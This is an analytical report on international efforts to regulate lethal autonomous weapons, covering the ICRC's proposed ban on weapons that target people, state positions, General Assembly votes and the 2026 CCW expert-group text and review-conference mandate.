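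The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent for going further. States first restricted mines that their victims set off, and later moved to a full prohibition on anti-personnel mines. The comparison fits in that a person triggers the weapon in both cases. But a mine can remain active for years after the soldiers who laid it have left, much longer than a drone with a short flight time.

The ICRC's ethical argument is that killing a person on the basis of a machine process undermines the human agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. By this argument, even a drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would be unacceptable. The ICRC president made both arguments in a 2024 speech, calling the ethical risks "too stark" and the potential harm to protected people too high.

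Several governments share the ethical concern. In A/79/88, Costa Rica objects to reducing human beings to data points. Sri Lanka considers ethics perhaps the most important part of the issue and invokes the Martens clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no specific rule applies. The Austrian chair of a 2024 conference in Vienna also raised the practical concern that weapons distinguishing between groups of people could inherit biases from their data and algorithms.

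The reason for drawing the line between people and vehicles is less obvious. When a loitering munition matches a tank to its target profile, the crew also die through a machine process, and nobody has chosen them individually. A defender of the ban can answer that the munition has selected a military object, whereas an anti-personnel drone uses the human body as its target pattern. This distinction is real, but someone who objects to any killing by machine process has little reason to limit the ban to weapons that target people.

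Norway takes a middle position on autonomous weapons that target people. It believes that properly applying humanitarian law is currently the most effective way to address ethical concerns, but it calls the targeting of humans an important question for a future instrument and does not rule out a ban. In its 2022 paper, China asked the expert group to distinguish anti-personnel from anti-equipment autonomous weapons, but did not propose prohibiting either class as such.

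A ban that went beyond existing humanitarian law would have precedents. Bruun notes that states restricted anti-personnel mines partly because they considered them inhumane. But she finds that national interests and strategic concerns seem to have influenced past weapons treaties most. These interests are a greater obstacle to the ICRC's ban than to the Franco-German one, because armies have more reason to want drones that can find enemy soldiers than weapons that set their own objectives.

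## Which states support or resist it, and what they have agreed

### The case against new rules

Russia is the most consistent opponent of the two-tier approach. In its reply for A/79/88, it rejects sorting autonomous weapons into "good" and "bad" ones and sees no grounds for new limits. Its position had not changed by September 2026, when the parties to the CCW met to prepare their review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, the Russian delegate saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, because humanitarian law already applies in full. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

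This position leaves room for a prohibited tier only if the tier adds nothing to existing law.

India is less opposed to limits as such. In its reply for A/79/88, it warned against stigmatizing technology and creating parallel forums. In September 2026 it added that rules should not impede legitimate research and that states live in "different security realities". It asked for more time to deliberate and a chance to compare how governments apply the principles they have already agreed. The concern about research has some basis. None of the main versions of the approach would restrict civilian technology, but the ICRC's bans would cover developing the prohibited weapons, and software that recognizes people has many civilian uses.

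Israel abstained in the First Committee in 2023 and voted against the draft resolution of October 2026. It also opposed binding rules at the review conference that November, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). According to UN General Assembly document A/79/88, at least one unnamed government told Guterres that humanitarian concerns alone are not enough to justify restricting a type of weapon.

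The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, but replies that states disagree on what it requires. Türkiye provided an example on the last day of the expert group's work in September 2026. According to another automatic UN transcript, its delegate accepted a series of sentences containing the word "must" only as far as Türkiye's own obligations go, and declined to treat them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. One of the sentences concerns legal reviews of new weapons, which are required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Türkiye is not a party to that protocol. Two governments can therefore endorse the same sentence when only one believes it is obliged to act on it.

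A treaty would remove such differences only among the states that joined it. The governments that now object would probably stay out, at least at first.

### Two tiers without a treaty

The United States and the United Kingdom share Russia's view of existing law, but they have put forward draft articles that fit a two-tier structure. Both resist making such rules binding. Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that the United States prefers discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. In September 2026 the British delegate asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and did not call for a treaty.

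Other governments also put agreement among the military powers first. Japan wanted to work towards rules that could command consensus, South Korea wanted all major states in the process, and China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. France was ready to negotiate an instrument but would accept less if others could not agree. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with politically binding commitments, which have no legal force.

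Austria, Panama and South Africa wanted treaty negotiations without further delay. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve any of the outstanding issues. States that agreed on the need for a treaty did not always agree on the forum, however. South Africa, like Russia and India, warned against moving the subject out of the CCW. It said separate processes could deepen the divisions between states. Panama doubted that an expert group without a negotiating mandate was worth its cost and proposed cutting its meetings to at most five days.

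### The votes in New York

Large majorities have supported every General Assembly resolution on the subject:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
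| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Løvold reports that five governments opposed the 2026 draft: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but voted no in 2025. The 2025 text was slightly more demanding. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", a phrase that resolution 79/62 does not contain. But this is a mild request, and the American administration had changed in January 2025, so the wording may not be the main reason for the change in vote.

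India voted against the draft in 2023 but was not among the three opponents in 2024 or the five in October 2026. It still objects to parallel forums, but it may have found the later resolutions easier to tolerate because they continued to direct the work to Geneva.

These majorities are weak evidence of support for two tiers, because the UN General Assembly can note a call without endorsing it. The preamble of resolution 79/62 only notes the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. A year later, resolution 80/57 describes his calls as calls to "commence negotiations", still "in line with a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations". In both preambles, the only prohibition the Assembly itself affirms is the existing one on weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law.

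The 2026 draft, L.37, went further and, according to Løvold, asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". But an instrument can be a political declaration, so a government could vote yes without supporting a treaty, let alone a ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots describes the need for two tiers as common ground among states and a good enough starting point for treaty negotiations, but the votes alone are not enough to establish that.

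The Assembly also held informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Under resolution 79/62, they were meant to further states' understanding of the issues, not to reach decisions. The Assembly invited the chair of the expert group to brief the consultations and asked that they follow one of the group's sessions if possible. In resolution 80/57, it noted the consultations "with appreciation" and encouraged states to hold further exchanges, but did not schedule another round.

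### The expert group's text of September 2026

The expert group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. By September 2025, Brazil was speaking for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, the number had passed 70.

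Despite this support, the draft could still change. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists wording on which the group had reached provisional consensus, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any delegation could therefore reopen a passage in the last week, and some delegations did so.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes this characterization very broad. In a network of sensors and weapons, a sensor might count as part of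 an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data into an attack.

On another part of the paragraph, the chair recorded the group's understanding that a system falls under the characterization if it chooses its targets from within a category. A "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning or carrying out the attack have already picked that group. On this understanding, a drone that searches an area for any tank is an autonomous weapon, while one sent against a tank column that a commander has identified might not be.

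The text has both tiers, and France said at the preparatory meeting that it confirms the "double approach" of prohibitions and regulations. The prohibitions stay close to existing law. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) highlights paragraph 32 of the July draft, which prohibits using a system if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. Türkiye's statement indicates that on the last day paragraph 32 was still among the provisions that use "must" and so sound binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the adopted text as restricting systems that cannot comply with international law.

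For the weapons that remain allowed, states agreed that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment". They also agreed on legal reviews, measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The United States, which rejects the term "meaningful human control", praised the passages on control and judgment as a critical advance. The agreed phrase omits the disputed word "meaningful". Türkiye stated that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control.

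Several provisions did not survive the final week. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported passages, and that the final version

- no longer refers to the design and development of weapons;
- covers only humanitarian law, not international law as a whole;
- leaves out ethical considerations; and
- drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

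IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, reports that a requirement for people to review targets identified by artificial intelligence was also removed. The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed-door talks and on documents it had seen. Austria's account broadly supports the Post's, saying that "a few delegations" proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it does not name them.

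Removing the predictability requirement matters most for the first tier. The ICRC had read that requirement together with paragraph 32, as two parts of one safeguard against indiscriminate attacks. A commander still has to anticipate what a weapon will do, but the text no longer requires the weapon itself to behave predictably. The cut is only partial, since the chair said the measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects.

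The text almost certainly does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. In August the ICRC recommended adding such a ban, along with a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, so the July draft did not have them in the form the ICRC wanted. The final session then weakened the text, and neither Human Rights Watch nor the chair mentions such a ban among its contents.

France and Germany did not get everything they wanted either. In September, France said the text was still missing some elements, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

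The report is not binding, and it does not resolve the disagreement about what should follow. It recommends that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Austria saw them as the basis for a protocol. Türkiye joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should be neither the basis for a treaty nor a step towards one.

### The review conference and its mandate

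Before the conference opened on 16 November, governments had proposed several ways to continue. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed negotiations on a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A cross-regional group of seven countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. France was flexible about the mandate, while Switzerland still wanted a binding instrument.

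The United States emphasized expert work, asking for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of this would be useful in any negotiation, but without a commitment to a treaty, it could also prolong the expert discussions for years.

Support for binding rules had grown quickly. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW, a majority. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding protocol (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters also gives a figure of around 100. That is still far fewer than the 163 governments that had voted for L.37 three weeks earlier. Some of the difference may come from UN members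 that are not parties to the CCW. The rest presumably wanted negotiations without committing to a binding result, or took no public position in Geneva.

Løvold, whose newsletter is sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the Peruvian proposal was weakened during the week. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its operative parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than negotiate, and preferred an "instrument or instruments" to a protocol. On Friday the proposal changed from a protocol to an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. This resembled the mixture Switzerland had said it could accept, but by then it was a concession to Russia and the United States.

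At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the sentence no longer mentioned the two tiers. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible for the outcome. His account of the week as a whole supports this, but he attributes the final objections to Russia alone.

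The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years but did not decide whether it will be binding. Their mandate does not include the two-tier structure, but the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, described the task in those terms. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says that the process should determine which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead. His description has no legal force, but it shows that the structure can remain part of the talks.

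Thöni called the result a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The mandate at least refers to an instrument. Russia had not wanted this in September, when it asked for the expert group to remain a forum for discussions. But any of the 128 parties can still block the instrument, and the CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

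Treaty supporters may be able to get around this within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol, and the Secretary-General asks all parties for their views. If a majority agrees, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts at 65 or more parties, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Panama had already suggested exploring this route in September. Human Rights Watch counts enough supporters to open such a conference. Adopting a protocol there could be harder, because Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Supporters could instead pursue negotiations outside the CCW, such as under the General Assembly, where Russia and the United States would have no veto.
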